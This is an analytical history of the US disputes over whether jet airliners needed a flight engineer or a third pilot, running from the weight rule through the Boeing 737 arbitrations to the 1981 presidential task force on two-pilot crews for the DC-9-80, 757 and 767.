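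The board's treatment of Eastern's other new aircraft, the Lockheed Electra, shows how much concern for jobs shaped a recommendation about safety. The Electra was a turboprop, whose turbine engines drove propellers. The board admitted that its reasoning should perhaps apply to the Electra too, but grouped it with the older aircraft "frankly as a means of overcoming their fears", meaning the engineers' fears of losing their jobs. That preserved 170 positions on Eastern's first 40 Electras for engineers with their existing qualifications. For the jets, the board recommended that Eastern pay to train its engineers as pilots. This was a humane way to settle a labour dispute, and the board at least stated its reasons openly.

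### The fourth crew member and the Feinsinger commission

American Airlines had promised the jet engineer's seat to its mechanics. It then faced a pilots' strike that would have grounded its expensive new aircraft, so it signed a second contract and added a third pilot. Other airlines did the same. The extra pilot sat in an observer's seat on full pay with no real duties, and people in the industry called him the "featherbird", after featherbedding, the practice of paying for workers a company doesn't need.

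Emergency Board No. 136 described how this happened at Northwest Airlines, whose engineers belonged to the machinists' union. From July 1960 Northwest flew its DC-8s with three pilots and an engineer. On 11 October the engineers refused to fly them without an agreement on pay. This grounded the aircraft because none of the pilots had an engineer's certificate. Northwest trained some of its pilots for the certificate and put the DC-8s back into service on 31 December with three pilots and no engineer from the machinists' union. On 9 January 1961 the engineers walked out across the whole airline, and the strike continued until President Kennedy appointed the board on 24 February.

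Northwest had flown the same type of aircraft with four people and then with three. The board saw no evidence that safety had fallen below an acceptable standard, but the three-person flights had been running for only a few months, so almost nothing short of a serious failure would have stood out. The board started from the premise that three people were enough, because nobody had seriously argued that safety or efficiency required a fourth.

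That consensus fits poorly with what the Civil Aeronautics Board had said in 1948. The featherbird had no controls, but he was a trained pilot and could keep watch. If an observer in the DC-6's jump seat improved safety, a fourth person on a DC-8 might have improved it a little too. The fourth person probably added less than the third, but no one had measured what either added.

A wider dispute over the third cockpit seat escalated in 1961. McLucas and colleagues record that the National Mediation Board, the federal agency for airline labour disputes, decided in favour of the pilots at one airline. Engineers feared the same outcome elsewhere, and labour action spread to other airlines. President Kennedy appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger, a labour mediator, to work out the rights of the competing unions.

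Feinsinger's commission and the Northwest board discussed their proposals together and published their reports on the same day, 24 May 1961. The commission had the broader task, which included deciding which union should represent the person in the third seat. Both dealt with the qualifications and training he needed. The Northwest board said that it was not competent to decide whether the law should require a mechanic's licence on jets, and that only the FAA could speak with authority on this. Even so, people appointed to end strikes did much of the work of deciding what an airliner's crew should be able to do.

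The airlines got rid of the fourth seat only after nearly six years of labour turmoil. ALPA members helped by crossing the engineers' picket lines and taking their places. By the end, pilots held the third seat at all but four US airlines, and the engineers' union had lost most of its strength.

### From weight to workload

According to McLucas and colleagues, the *Jet Transport Cockpit Study* of 1964 concluded that the minimum crew should depend on how complex the operation was and how much work it created. They credit the study to the Civil Aeronautics Board, but the FAA is more likely to have written it because it had taken over the safety rules long before 1964. Confirming this would require checking the study itself.

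The FAA dropped the weight limit in April 1965. According to the second part of Komons's history in FAA World (1981), it did so because weight was a poor guide to how many crew members an aircraft needed, and because manufacturers could now automate most of the engineer's duties or safely give them to the pilots. The British Aircraft Corporation and Douglas had already applied to have their short-range jets, the BAC-111 and the DC-9, certified for two pilots.

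A contributor to the forum thread *Boeing 737 Certification rules as a two crew aircraft* says that Douglas delivered the first DC-9s with one fuel tank disconnected to keep their weight down, and supplied the parts to reconnect it after the rule changed. The contributor cites no document. If the story is true, Douglas avoided the need for an engineer by limiting how much fuel the aircraft could carry, which did not make the pilots' work easier.

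Instead of applying a weight limit, the FAA would examine each new type and decide how many crew members its workload required. A light but complicated aircraft could no longer avoid scrutiny as the DC-4 largely had, and a manufacturer that simplified a heavy aircraft's cockpit could qualify for a smaller crew. The assessment also covered crew incapacitation, which a weight limit could not.

The change applied only to new designs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight engineer* (1965), types certified before 2 January 1964 still needed an engineer if they weighed more than 80,000 pounds, so the 707 and the DC-8 kept theirs. This was cautious and protected existing jobs, but it also meant that the FAA did not remove the engineer from an aircraft that had one and compare the results. Later comparisons of two-person and three-person crews would therefore mostly be comparisons of newer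 and older aircraft.

The change also moved the decision to an earlier stage. The weight limit had restricted what an airline could operate, but the FAA now decided whether a new type needed a flight engineer when it approved the design, largely on the manufacturer's evidence. A manufacturer that could show a low workload could sell an aircraft that was cheaper to fly. This gave manufacturers a good reason to build better cockpits, but also a reason to choose measurements that made the workload look low.

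Outsiders could not easily check the evidence. An aircraft's weight was public, but much of the data on its cockpit belonged to the manufacturer. ALPA's president, J. J. O'Donnell, later accused the FAA of certifying aircraft "behind closed doors" and asked to take part in the process. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, refused, saying that an open process would give manufacturers' confidential data to their competitors and that the agency could investigate independently. Competitors would have valued the data, but keeping it confidential meant that the people who flew the aircraft, and who had the most to lose from a smaller crew, could not test the case for one.

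The new criteria left out cross-checks between crew members, so they gave no weight to the extra crew member's monitoring, which the Civil Aeronautics Board had relied on in 1948. The FAA certified the DC-9 and the BAC-111 for two pilots in 1965, with little controversy.

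## The Boeing 737 dispute, 1965 to 1981

The pilots' union, ALPA, accepted two-pilot crews in the DC-9 and the BAC-111, but in November 1966 it adopted a mandatory policy known as Article XX. Every new type of turbine-powered airliner certified from then on was to carry at least three pilots, except for stretched versions of twin-engined types already in service. According to FAA World, the immediate target was the Boeing 737, a short-range twin-engined jet.

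Airlines had already begun to order the 737. Piedmont Aviation, a regional airline in the south-eastern United States, decided in 1965 to buy twelve (Judge Eugene Gordon, *Piedmont Aviation, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Ass'n, Internat'l*, 1972). According to a contributor to the forum thread *Boeing 737 Certification rules as a two crew aircraft*, Boeing then built mock-ups of the cockpit for the FAA and ALPA. ALPA concluded that the aircraft needed three pilots, while the FAA tentatively accepted the design. The contributor adds that in the summer of 1967, United's pilots voted 92% in favour of a strike if the airline flew the 737 with fewer than three pilots. A forum post is weak evidence for an exact figure, but the vote fits what United's pilots did later.

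The FAA certified the 737 for two pilots in December 1967.

### Who required the third pilot

Boeing offered the 737 as a two-pilot design, and the FAA approved it as one. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022), an article in ALPA's magazine, wrongly states that Boeing required a captain, copilot and flight engineer on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. *Pilots May Want Three In Boeings*, a New Zealand newspaper report published in November 1967, before the aircraft was certified, described the 737s coming off the production line as designed for two pilots. New Zealand's pilots' association thought it might still want a third person for the first nine months, while it evaluated the new type.

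In the United States, union pressure, contracts and arbitrators' rulings put a third person in the 737 cockpit at some airlines but not others. FAA World lists six that carried one for a time: United, Aloha, Wien, Western, Piedmont and Frontier. He was a third pilot rather than a flight engineer, and he sat on the centre jump seat because he had no station of his own. The airline had to give up that seat if an FAA inspector arrived unannounced, so it could not give the third pilot any duty that the crew depended on. One pilot who had flown both the DC-9 and the 737 called it "the most nonproductive job in the aircraft".

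The third pilot could still watch and listen, though, and United and ALPA tried to find out what that was worth.

### The United evaluation

United received its first 737 in February 1968, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The airline and the union jointly evaluated the crew and reported in March 1969. According to McLucas and colleagues, the study relied on observations by 737 pilots and found that the third crew member identified significantly more nearby aircraft, and significantly more missed flight procedures, than either of the two pilots.

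In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board had asserted that an extra person watching from the jump seat would help. The United study was an attempt to count what that person noticed. The summary does not give the number of flights, the size of the differences or the method of recording, so it is impossible to judge how large the benefit was.

The 1981 task force thought it "neither surprising nor significant" that the third person saw other aircraft sooner and more often, because every crew member had a vested interest in the outcome. This concern was reasonable. The crews were pilots, their union wanted a third pilot in the cockpit, and a good performance by the third pilot would help to keep him there. That gave him a reason to search the sky harder than on a normal flight, and the other two a reason to let him call out traffic first.

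But a motive to produce a result does not show that the result is false, and the traffic finding can also be explained without bias. The two pilots were flying the aircraft, talking on the radio and reading instruments, while the third man had little to do except look out. He probably would have seen more traffic even if nobody had a stake in the result. The task force's review of near-collision reports from three-person crews gives this some support. The third person was the first to see the other aircraft in 37% of the cases where someone saw it in time to act.

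The task force also applied its objection only to the traffic sightings and did not explain how a vested interest would account for the missed procedures. A crew either completed a checklist item or left it out, and an observer could not create an omission by looking harder for one. He could have padded the count with trivial slips, and the pilots could have been deliberately careless, though that seems unlikely in an airliner. The objection therefore weakens the findings on missed procedures less than those on traffic.

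The study compared the third person with each pilot separately, a problem the task force did not raise. For safety, the important measure is how much the third person noticed that both pilots missed. Suppose 100 aircraft pass nearby, and the captain sees 40, the copilot sees 40 and the third person sees 60. If the captain and copilot see different aircraft, they cover 80 between them, and the third person's 60 could all be among those. If they see the same 40, all of the third person's 60 could be new. We therefore cannot tell from his higher score where his contribution falls between 0 and 60.

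The comparison is also unfair to the pilots on missed procedures. A pilot who forgets a step usually doesn't know it, so an observer will nearly always be better at spotting the omission. The fair comparison is with the other pilot, who might have caught the same omission a few seconds later. Two pilots may also look out less when they know a third is keeping watch, in which case they would have caught some of what he catches if he weren't there.

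United and ALPA could have dealt with most of these problems by flying some trips with two pilots and some with three. Observers employed by neither side could have recorded every missed procedure and whether anybody corrected it, and radar could have supplied an independent list of the traffic. The study gives some reason to believe that the third pilot caught things, but it doesn't show how many of them two pilots would have missed, which the arbitrators needed to know.

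### The rulings on United, Aloha and Wien

After what McLucas and colleagues call an extended evaluation involving United, federal arbitrators concluded that two pilots should eventually be able to fly the 737, but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was being introduced. They ordered United to carry three for the length of its contract with the pilots. The task force's chronology dates the order to 1970, but a federal appeals court described it in September 1969, and the court's sequence of events places it before that June, so it probably came in the first half of 1969.

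Keeping an extra person while an aircraft is new is a sensible precaution, because crews are still learning the cockpit and the manufacturer is still finding faults. But such a precaution needs a test for when to end it, such as an error rate that two-pilot crews must stay below. The arbitrators instead tied the third pilot to the labour contract, whose expiry date had no connection to how well crews were flying. United kept the third pilot until 1981, when the 737 had been in service for thirteen years.

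The United decision influenced Western, Wien and Frontier, which also accepted three-person crews. Aloha Airlines, which flew between the Hawaiian islands, contested the need for a third crew member and won in 1971. The arbitrator allowed Aloha two pilots because its flights had little traffic and good weather, but he endorsed three-person crews for other 737 operations in the United States.

In 1973, an arbitrator reached the opposite decision for Wien Air Alaska. He or she found the airline's operating conditions closer to United's than to Aloha's and approved a three-person cockpit crew.

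There was some logic in this, because bad weather and heavy traffic do add to the pilots' work, and the FAA's own criteria included the kind of operation an aircraft would be used for. But the FAA had certified the 737 for two pilots without limiting them to good weather or light traffic, so the arbitrators were in effect adding a condition that the regulator had thought unnecessary. They were entitled to ask for more than the legal minimum. However, deciding crew size by traffic and weather required a threshold for each, and the task force's account of the rulings contains none. The Wien arbitrator was left to judge which of two earlier cases Alaska resembled, and the first of those rested on a precaution for a new aircraft.

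### Piedmont in court

Piedmont and its pilots signed a contract on 24 July 1968 that settled everything except the size of the 737's crew. They agreed to fly with three pilots until the arbitrators had decided the United case. When the arbitrators chose three, ALPA said the agreement required Piedmont to keep the third pilot, while Piedmont said it only had to reopen negotiations.

Negotiation and mediation failed. In June 1969 the National Mediation Board offered arbitration, which Piedmont refused and the union did not answer. Piedmont tried to fly with two-pilot crews on 21 July, and its pilots went on strike, cutting off air service to eleven cities in North Carolina and seven in Virginia. A district court ordered them back to work in August.

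On appeal, Judge John Butzner (1969) of the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, upheld the order banning a strike in *Piedmont Aviation, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International*, but required Piedmont to keep the working conditions that existed before the strike, including the third pilot. The Railway Labor Act required both sides to make every reasonable effort to agree, and Piedmont had evidence that the union would not discuss a crew of two because its own bylaw forbade it. Butzner held that the union could not use its bylaw as a reason for refusing to bargain, since the FAA had certified the 737 for two, but he did not treat the certificate as proof that two pilots were enough.

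The court did not consider whether the third pilot made flights safer when it ordered the airline to keep carrying him. It was right not to, because the case was about the duty to bargain. In 1972 Gordon ruled that the dispute was over the meaning of the 1968 agreement and belonged before an industry board that interpreted such agreements.

By then the parties had signed a new contract, and Piedmont announced that it would use two pilots from January 1973. ALPA asked a court to stop the change and lost. The Fourth Circuit's *Piedmont Aviation, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association International* (1974) shows that the two sides were still arguing over the old injunction eighteen months later. In FAA World, Komons attributed the change to persuasion, with higher pay and shorter hours offered in exchange for the third pilot. That may be how the dispute ended, but ALPA's attempt to block the change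 suggests that at least part of the union had not yet been persuaded.

### Frontier and the Wien strike

Frontier's pilots accepted a contract in 1976 that removed the third pilot, also in exchange for better terms. The trade was awkward for a union that had defended the third seat on safety grounds. The pilots may have concluded from experience that the third pilot added little, or they may have thought he added something, but less than those terms were worth to them. Passengers, who would bear some of any added risk, had no say in the contract.

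Wien's pilots held out longest. Their contract expired in November 1976, mediation failed, and they went on strike around 7 May 1977. McLucas and colleagues attribute the strike to Wien's decision to cut the 737's crew to two, but the *Report to the President by the Emergency Board No. 95-504* (1979) gives a fuller account, in which the dispute also involved pay, pensions and a "hire-fire practice" that had cost some pilots their seniority. Wien hired replacement pilots and kept flying most of its routes.

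Much of Alaska depended on aircraft. As the strike continued, villages, businesses and Alaska Native organisations appealed to Washington for help, and one petition had 4,000 names. In October 1978 Congress included a section in the Airline Deregulation Act directing President Carter to appoint an emergency board, the first time it had ordered one for a particular strike.

The board held weeks of hearings and compiled a record of more than 1,700 pages, but declined to give a judgement on crew size. It said that it had too little time, that distinguished arbitrators had already examined the question several times, and that it did not question their conclusions. In the same passage it "strongly" urged a two-pilot crew for Wien's 737s, the opposite of what the 1973 arbitrator had approved.

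The rest of the settlement explains how it could do this. The striking pilots would return to work in order of seniority, ahead of the replacements, who would lose their places. Wien would also give up its hire-fire practice. In return, the company got its two-pilot cockpit. Both sides accepted on 8 February 1979, after 21 months. The settlement was a practical way to end a miserable strike, but it was not evidence about safety, and the board was careful not to present it as such. The board did suggest that for future aircraft the parties should settle the question during certification, using "proper methods and criteria", before it reached the bargaining table.

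That left United and Western as the only US airlines with three pilots in their 737s. United's pilots agreed to fly with two in August 1981, a month after the presidential task force found two-person crews safe in the newer DC-9-80. FAA World attributes the change partly to the task force and partly to competition. By one estimate, a third pilot cost up to $200,000 a year for each aircraft, since an airline needed about four crews to keep one jet busy. After Congress deregulated fares and routes, United could not easily pass this cost on to passengers. An official of the United pilots' union said the extra pilot had "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position."

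Freeze wrote that ALPA agreed to two-pilot crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe. The task force's review did come before United's contract, but at Piedmont, Frontier and Wien, bargaining over pay, hours and jobs had ended the use of a third pilot years earlier.

### The natural experiment

For more than a decade, some US airlines flew the 737 with two crew members and others flew it with three. This was a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control give similar groups different treatment, so the results can be compared. Researchers could compare the crews without also comparing newer aircraft with older ones, because the only physical difference in the cockpit was a third man on the jump seat.

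The airlines also changed over at different times:

| Airline | Move to two pilots | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 1971 | Arbitrator's ruling |
| Piedmont | January 1973, as announced | Company decision, after a new contract |
| Frontier | 1976 | Contract |
| Wien | Company decision in 1977; pilots accepted in 1979 | Strike and settlement |
| United | 1981 | Contract |
| Western | Still flying with three in August 1981 | |

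A simple comparison between airlines would have been misleading, since Aloha got two pilots because its flying was easy. But airlines changed crew size at different times, so a researcher could have measured errors at Piedmont before and after January 1973 and used United, which kept its third pilot throughout, to account for other changes in those years, such as traffic or training. Frontier's change in 1976 would have provided a second test. Wien's would have been less useful, because the airline replaced its striking pilots at about the same time.

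Accidents were too rare to show reliably whether crew size affected safety. The task force found about 1.5 crew-related accidents per million departures in two-person jets. At that rate, it would take roughly 15 million departures with each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the accident rate. By 1981, two-person jets of all types had made a little over 19 million departures in US airline service.

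A study could have compared how often crews of each size made smaller errors. If crews strayed from their assigned altitude once in a thousand flights, about 24,000 flights with each crew size would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Twelve 737s flying eight times a day each would reach that number in about eight months. Authorities were already counting navigation errors this way over the North Atlantic. Neither the FAA nor the airlines appear to have set up anything similar for the 737 over the United States.

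When the task force looked back in 1981, it had to use records kept for other purposes. It found eight crew-related violations of the regulations on 737s between 1975 and 1979, five with two pilots and three with three pilots, which was too few to compare. It came closest to a finding with a voluntary reporting scheme, in which two-person crews of twin-engined jets seemed to report straying from their altitude more often than three-person 737 crews did. The task force did not think unverified reports could settle the matter.

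It also rejected a union proposal to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes. It argued that training, procedures, experience and personality all affect performance, so no practical experiment could reliably isolate the effect of crew size. That objection is fair for a few dozen simulator flights but weaker for tens of thousands of airline flights, over which differences in personality would largely average out, though differences between airlines would not.

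Even a well-run comparison would have measured only the value of an observer, because the third pilot on the 737 had no instruments to manage and no regular part in the crew's procedures. A flight engineer with his own panel might have been more valuable, because he relieved the pilots of work, or less valuable, because his panel kept him from watching them.

The decade showed that airlines could fly the 737 routinely with two pilots, as the FAA had predicted. It also showed that pilots' opinions could do little to settle the dispute over safety. McLucas and colleagues found that pilots used to three-person cockpits tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two generally saw no difference. ALPA's members divided in much the same way. In May 1974, the union's executive board decided that the DC-9-50, a longer DC-9, needed three pilots. That November, DC-9 pilots led the vote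 that overturned the decision.

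## The 1981 presidential task force and its decision

In November 1974, ALPA's directors allowed two pilots in the DC-9-50 but voted that every jet airliner certified from 1975 onwards, including stretched versions of existing models, must carry three. This rule covered the next version, the DC-9-80. In August 1977, McDonnell Douglas applied to certify it with a crew of two, and the FAA agreed in August 1980. Pilots picketed the White House that October, and the union then threatened to stop the country's airlines for a day.

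### The walkout threat and the three experts

ALPA set the stoppage for 2 March 1981, six weeks after President Reagan took office. According to Komons's history for the FAA (1981), Drew Lewis, the new Secretary of Transportation, met O'Donnell, the union's president, on 20 February. Lewis then announced that Reagan would appoint a task force to review the DC-9-80's certificate and consider the Boeing 757 and 767, which Boeing was still developing. O'Donnell had promised that the union would abide by the task force's findings.

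Hopkins (2000) writes in *Flying the Line Volume II*, a history the union commissioned, that O'Donnell never meant the walkout to happen. A similar protest in 1972 had fizzled, and he thought a second attempt would be "an absolute catastrophe". He had quietly supported Reagan's campaign and understood that he would get a review in return. Tom Ashwood, a senior union officer, told Hopkins that the results "were known beforehand". Hopkins offers no document to support this, and his account has slips, such as dating the cancelled walkout to 1980. A fixed result would explain why O'Donnell promised in advance to obey the decision, but so would a wish to be rid of a policy that had set United's pilots against Delta's.

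Reagan appointed three people to the task force on 5 March. John McLucas, the chairman, ran a division of the satellite company Comsat and had earlier led the Air Force and the FAA. Fred Drinkwater, head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, had commanded large jet transports for 15 years. Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, had been a test pilot. Their official biographies list no work for an airline, an airliner manufacturer or a union, but McLucas was judging the FAA, which he had once run.

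The task force had 120 days to say whether two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and whether certifying such aircraft was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote safety. Reagan explained that the FAA would normally have answered these questions, but that it had no administrator or deputy at the time.

McLucas and his colleagues held ten days of public hearings in May and heard from 16 airlines, manufacturers, unions and others. They visited factories in the United States and Europe, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, and borrowed most of their specialists from NASA and the Air Force. Only the task force, its staff and a witness's own representative could question a witness. Boeing and ALPA therefore could not question each other's witnesses directly, but they could reply to each other during three days of rebuttals.

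### What each side stood to gain

Jet fuel cost 55% more in 1980 than in 1979. Airlines badly wanted the fuel savings of the DC-9-80, which was 40% more fuel-efficient than the Boeing 727, the most widely used jet in the United States. A third pilot would have cost $200,000 a year per aircraft, or $10 million a year for an airline with 50 of these jets, and manufacturers expected the added cost to reduce sales. With four crews per jet, adding a third pilot to each crew would have created about 200 more pilot jobs in the same fleet.

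The stakes were even higher for the Boeing jets, because airlines expected to fly them for decades. Key.Aero reports that Eastern, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member. Because Boeing was designing the 757 and 767 with identical cockpits so that pilots could fly both, a decision about one would probably settle the other.

McLucas and colleagues refused to treat either side's case as a cover for its interests. They argued that pilots would lose their jobs if needless costs ruined their employers, and that airlines would lose their passengers if they removed a crew member who was needed. This is a decent reply to suspicions of bad faith, but it is less reassuring about honest error because it assumes that an airline would know which crew members it needed. If a smaller crew raised the accident rate slightly, an airline might save money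 for ten years without having an accident that revealed the mistake.

### The two cases

The unions, ALPA and the Flight Engineers' International Association, generally argued that three-person crews were safer than two-person crews, not that two-person crews were unsafe. Manufacturers, most airlines and many pilots replied that two-person crews were at least as safe, and some thought they were safer. Pilots' opinions could not settle the dispute because pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

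| Issue | Case for three | Case for two |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Peaks arrive without warning and can overwhelm two people | Automation has removed the engineer's work, and two trained pilots can handle any situation they are reasonably likely to meet |
| Reliability | Automatic systems fail more often than manufacturers admit, and failures add to the pilots' work | The new systems have a good record, and critical ones have backups |
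| Distraction | A third person can deal with cabin problems and company messages | Airlines should keep these out of the cockpit, and a bored third person is a distraction too |
| Coordination | A third person catches errors before they become accidents | Pairs work together more closely and check each other better |
| Incapacitation | A third person can restrain a collapsed pilot and help to land | The remaining pilot can reach every control, whereas a collapsed engineer forces a pilot to leave his seat |
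| Other traffic | A third pair of eyes will see some aircraft that the pilots miss | The third seat has a poor view, and better traffic control will do more good |

O'Donnell compared the third pilot to a backup system. Manufacturers install spare pumps and computers because two are unlikely to fail at once, and he thought the same held for people. The comparison works if crew members make mistakes independently. If each misses a certain error one time in ten, two will both miss it one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. But if all three trust the same autopilot, the third may add very little. Unlike a spare pump, an underemployed engineer can also distract the others, for example by starting a conversation during the descent.

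The engineers' union made a more specific argument about automation at the FAA's *Third Human Factors Workshop on Aviation* (1981), two weeks after Reagan appointed the task force. Donald Thielke, the union's vice-president for air safety, said a computer could watch the aircraft's systems only for the failures its designers had foreseen. If several things went wrong at once, it would show the crew one fault at a time, in an order the designers had chosen. It might also respond to a false signal by switching off equipment that was working. An engineer could compare the signal with other readings and notice that it made no sense.

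Thielke gave four examples of automation going wrong in flight, but they only partly support his case. In one, a device for levelling off at a chosen altitude failed, the pilots did not notice, and the aircraft went well below the intended height. A third crew member might have noticed. In two of the others, the pilots saw the problem but were slow to act, once while the autopilot turned the aircraft more than 45 degrees the wrong way. Those crews needed to take over sooner, and it is not obvious that another observer would have made them do so. Thielke also cited a finding that a system with a human in it is more reliable than a heavily duplicated system without one, but a two-pilot cockpit already has two humans in it, so this finding does not show that a third is needed.

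The unions had a stronger case on the minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken when an airliner departs. Pilots complained at the hearings that airlines often sent aircraft out with too many items out of order. An aircraft may need no engineer partly because an automatic system does some of the work. If that system is broken at departure, the pilots must do its work without an engineer to help. McLucas and colleagues thought the FAA had dealt with this adequately for the DC-9-80. For later aircraft, they recommended testing combinations of failures as part of the decision on crew size.

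The task force also found the unions' position inconsistent. ALPA and the engineers wanted a third person to look out for traffic, yet they favoured a cockpit in which he sat facing a side panel and had a worse view. The manufacturers had exaggerated how little the third person could see, using drawings that assumed he never moved his head.

The task force reasoned less carefully about crew coordination. It found that psychological research gave no compelling reason to prefer any particular team size, and that most of the studies were laboratory exercises that bore little resemblance to work in a cockpit. It also called the evidence on cross-checking equivocal. It then concluded that larger crews are harder to integrate, citing accidents, incidents and "relevant research", but did not explain how inconclusive evidence supported that conclusion.

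### How time-line analysis works

McDonnell Douglas had to show that two pilots could do the work. One of its main tools was time-line analysis, in which an analyst divides a flight into short periods, lists a pilot's observable tasks in each one, and adds up how long they take. Workload is the time the tasks require divided by the time available.

In an invented example, a pilot has 18 seconds of tasks in the first minute of an approach, 54 in the second and 18 in the last, so workload is 30%, then 90%, then 30%, with an average of 50%. The manufacturer then fits an automatic throttle. In the busy minute, the pilot now spends 2 seconds selecting a speed instead of 12 seconds moving the throttles by hand. The tasks in that minute now take 44 seconds, so its workload falls to 73% and the average falls to 44%.

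But a careful pilot will also check that the throttle is holding the right speed. If that takes 10 seconds of looking and thinking, the pilot has as much to do in the busy minute as before. The analysis leaves out those seconds because an observer can't see the pilot doing anything.

The DC-9-80's digital flight guidance system replaced the older autopilot and several related devices, and included an automatic throttle that worked throughout the flight instead of only on the approach. Douglas concluded that workload had fallen, mainly because the pilots had fewer observable tasks. Two airline pilots who flew the aircraft testified that the system reduced workload but that they still had to monitor it. Douglas conceded that its method for assessing workload did not account for mental work.

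ALPA also objected to the use of averages. The analysis is meant to find the moments when a pilot has too much to do, and an average can hide them, as the 50% average in the example hides a minute at 90%.

The union's measurement was worse. It counted the duties in the aircraft's manuals and checklists and found significantly more work on the DC-9-80 than on three jets with crews of three. McLucas and colleagues pointed out that many of these duties came before take-off or after landing, when there was usually no hurry. The count also ignored how quickly tasks arrived and how difficult they were, as did the pilots' count of switches and dials in the 1940s. Time-line analysis accounts for the pace of the work, but it too counts ten seconds of routine the same as ten seconds of hard thought.

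### The simulated airline flights

Douglas and the FAA also flew the DC-9-80 as if it were in airline service. These flights were part of a test programme of more than 1,000 hours, and FAA staff took part in about 40% of it. Each crew flew for three days in a row, by day and night, through busy airspace and whatever weather they met. The planners scheduled longer hours and more landings than most airlines did, to tire the pilots realistically. They also staged equipment failures, late changes to the approach, emergencies and the collapse of a pilot. Observers took notes, recorders captured sound and pictures, and the pilots rated their workload.

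All the evaluators agreed that two people could fly the aircraft safely, but every pilot worked for Douglas or the FAA. ALPA wanted line pilots to take part because test pilots may cope better with an unfamiliar cockpit, and because the test pilots' employers had an interest in the programme.

ALPA then read the pilots' daily logs and found many errors. It accepted that workload had never been high on these flights, but asked how many mistakes crews would make when workload was high. McLucas and colleagues reported this objection without giving the number or severity of the errors. The FAA replied that it had neither the simulators nor the techniques to measure error rates as the union wanted.

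The errors undermine the workload argument that Douglas and the FAA made for two pilots. It assumed that a crew with enough time will fly safely, but these crews had enough time and still made mistakes. The errors do not prove that the DC-9-80 needed a third person, since every crew makes some and nobody knew whether a third person would have caught these. Someone should have gone through the logs and recorded whether anyone noticed each error, who noticed it, and how long it took. That would have taken little extra work, since the flights were over and the tapes already existed.

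ALPA had also written scenarios for a full simulator, with realistic traffic control and a series of developing problems. The FAA and Douglas included many of these conditions in the test flights but never ran the whole set in a simulator. Manufacturers said that they could not build an accurate simulator until flight tests had shown how the aircraft behaved, and that waiting for one would cause long and expensive delays. Airbus, however, planned to have a training simulator for the last three months of testing its A310 and to use it for situations too dangerous to try in the air, while an observer recorded the crew's errors. McLucas and colleagues described this plan approvingly and recommended more simulation, but did not think the lack of full simulation counted against the DC-9-80.

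### The task force's reasoning

On 2 July 1981, a day before the deadline, the task force unanimously concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that the FAA had certified it properly. It also judged that adding a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

The task force had substantial reasons for accepting two pilots on the DC-9-80. Airlines had flown earlier DC-9s with two pilots for about 16 years. The FAA had found ten changes from the DC-9-50 that reduced the pilots' work, nine of which eliminated a task. Douglas thought two other changes increased it slightly. The new guidance system changed how many tasks the pilots had, but the task force thought it did not change the kind of job they did. Distractions and poor traffic control were problems for crews of every size, and the task force preferred to address them directly. It also found no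 reliable difference between the accident records of aircraft with two-person and three-person crews.

These were good grounds for deciding that the FAA had followed the law, which requires only a sufficient crew, but weaker grounds for deciding that a third person would add nothing. Douglas and the FAA had compared each DC-9 with the one before it, so if the original two-pilot DC-9 had lost a useful cross-check in 1965, every later version could match its predecessor and still lack the cross-check.

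The task force defended time-line analysis, along with pilots' ratings, as the "state of the art". It said that Douglas could have added other techniques, but that nobody had validated one well enough for the FAA to require it. It also doubted that they would have changed the result. This clears Douglas and the FAA of negligence, but it doesn't show that the method could detect what the unions were worried about. Even if a medical test is the best available, a negative result should not reassure the patient much if the test misses most cases.

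The National Research Council's *Aircrew-Vehicle System Interaction* (1982) evaluated NASA's research on pilots and automation. Its committee, which first met a week before the task force reported, found that researchers lacked organised data and a validated method for predicting how automation would affect human performance. It warned that without these, more automation might introduce new risks. The committee's twelve members included the manager who was integrating the 757 and 767 cockpits at Boeing, the chief human factors engineer at Douglas, and a consultant to the task force. They were not discussing crew size, but the argument for reducing it depended on predicting how automation would affect pilots' performance.

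Because there was no reliable method to settle the question, one side had to bear the uncertainty. ALPA wanted to keep the third crew member until researchers knew more, though it conceded that he might one day become unnecessary. The task force saw no reason to wait. In practice, Douglas had to show only that two pilots could manage by the accepted tests, while the unions had to show that a third would make flying safer. The unions lacked access to much of the design data and could not order the experiment that might have helped them.

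That experiment was the test with both crew sizes that they had requested without success. The FAA said it could not legally require such a test, because it could only accept or reject the design a manufacturer submitted. ALPA answered that the law let the FAA require any test it reasonably thought necessary for safety. McLucas and colleagues left the legal question open. They doubted that any test could isolate the effect of crew size, and they said the DC-9-80 did not warrant one.

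Yet Boeing was about to make a good test of two- and three-person crews possible. It planned to certify the 767 with a crew of three in July 1982 and with a crew of two in February 1983. The two versions would coexist for a time, and the three-person version would have a working engineer's station, which the 737 had lacked. The task force listed both dates but did not suggest comparing the versions.

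The task force's judgement on the 757 and 767 is the hardest to defend. Neither aircraft had flown, though the task force had seen mock-ups of the cockpits and tried some of the 767's systems in a simulator. It acknowledged that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether the aircraft met the rules on crew size, and that certification might show one type to be safer with two people and another with three. It nevertheless announced that both could "potentially" fly safely with two and that a third person would not be justified.

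The first half of that conclusion was reasonable because it was qualified by "potentially". The new cockpits were expected to have more backup systems and clearer displays, and Boeing had planned more than 1,300 hours of flight tests for each type. It also intended to track where pilots looked and for how long, and to estimate mental workload, which answered part of ALPA's criticism. But the second half, about the third crew member, was unqualified, and the task force reached it before those tests had begun. Boeing's benchmark was also awkward, because it aimed to show that the pilots would have no more work than on a 737, which United was still flying with a crew of three.

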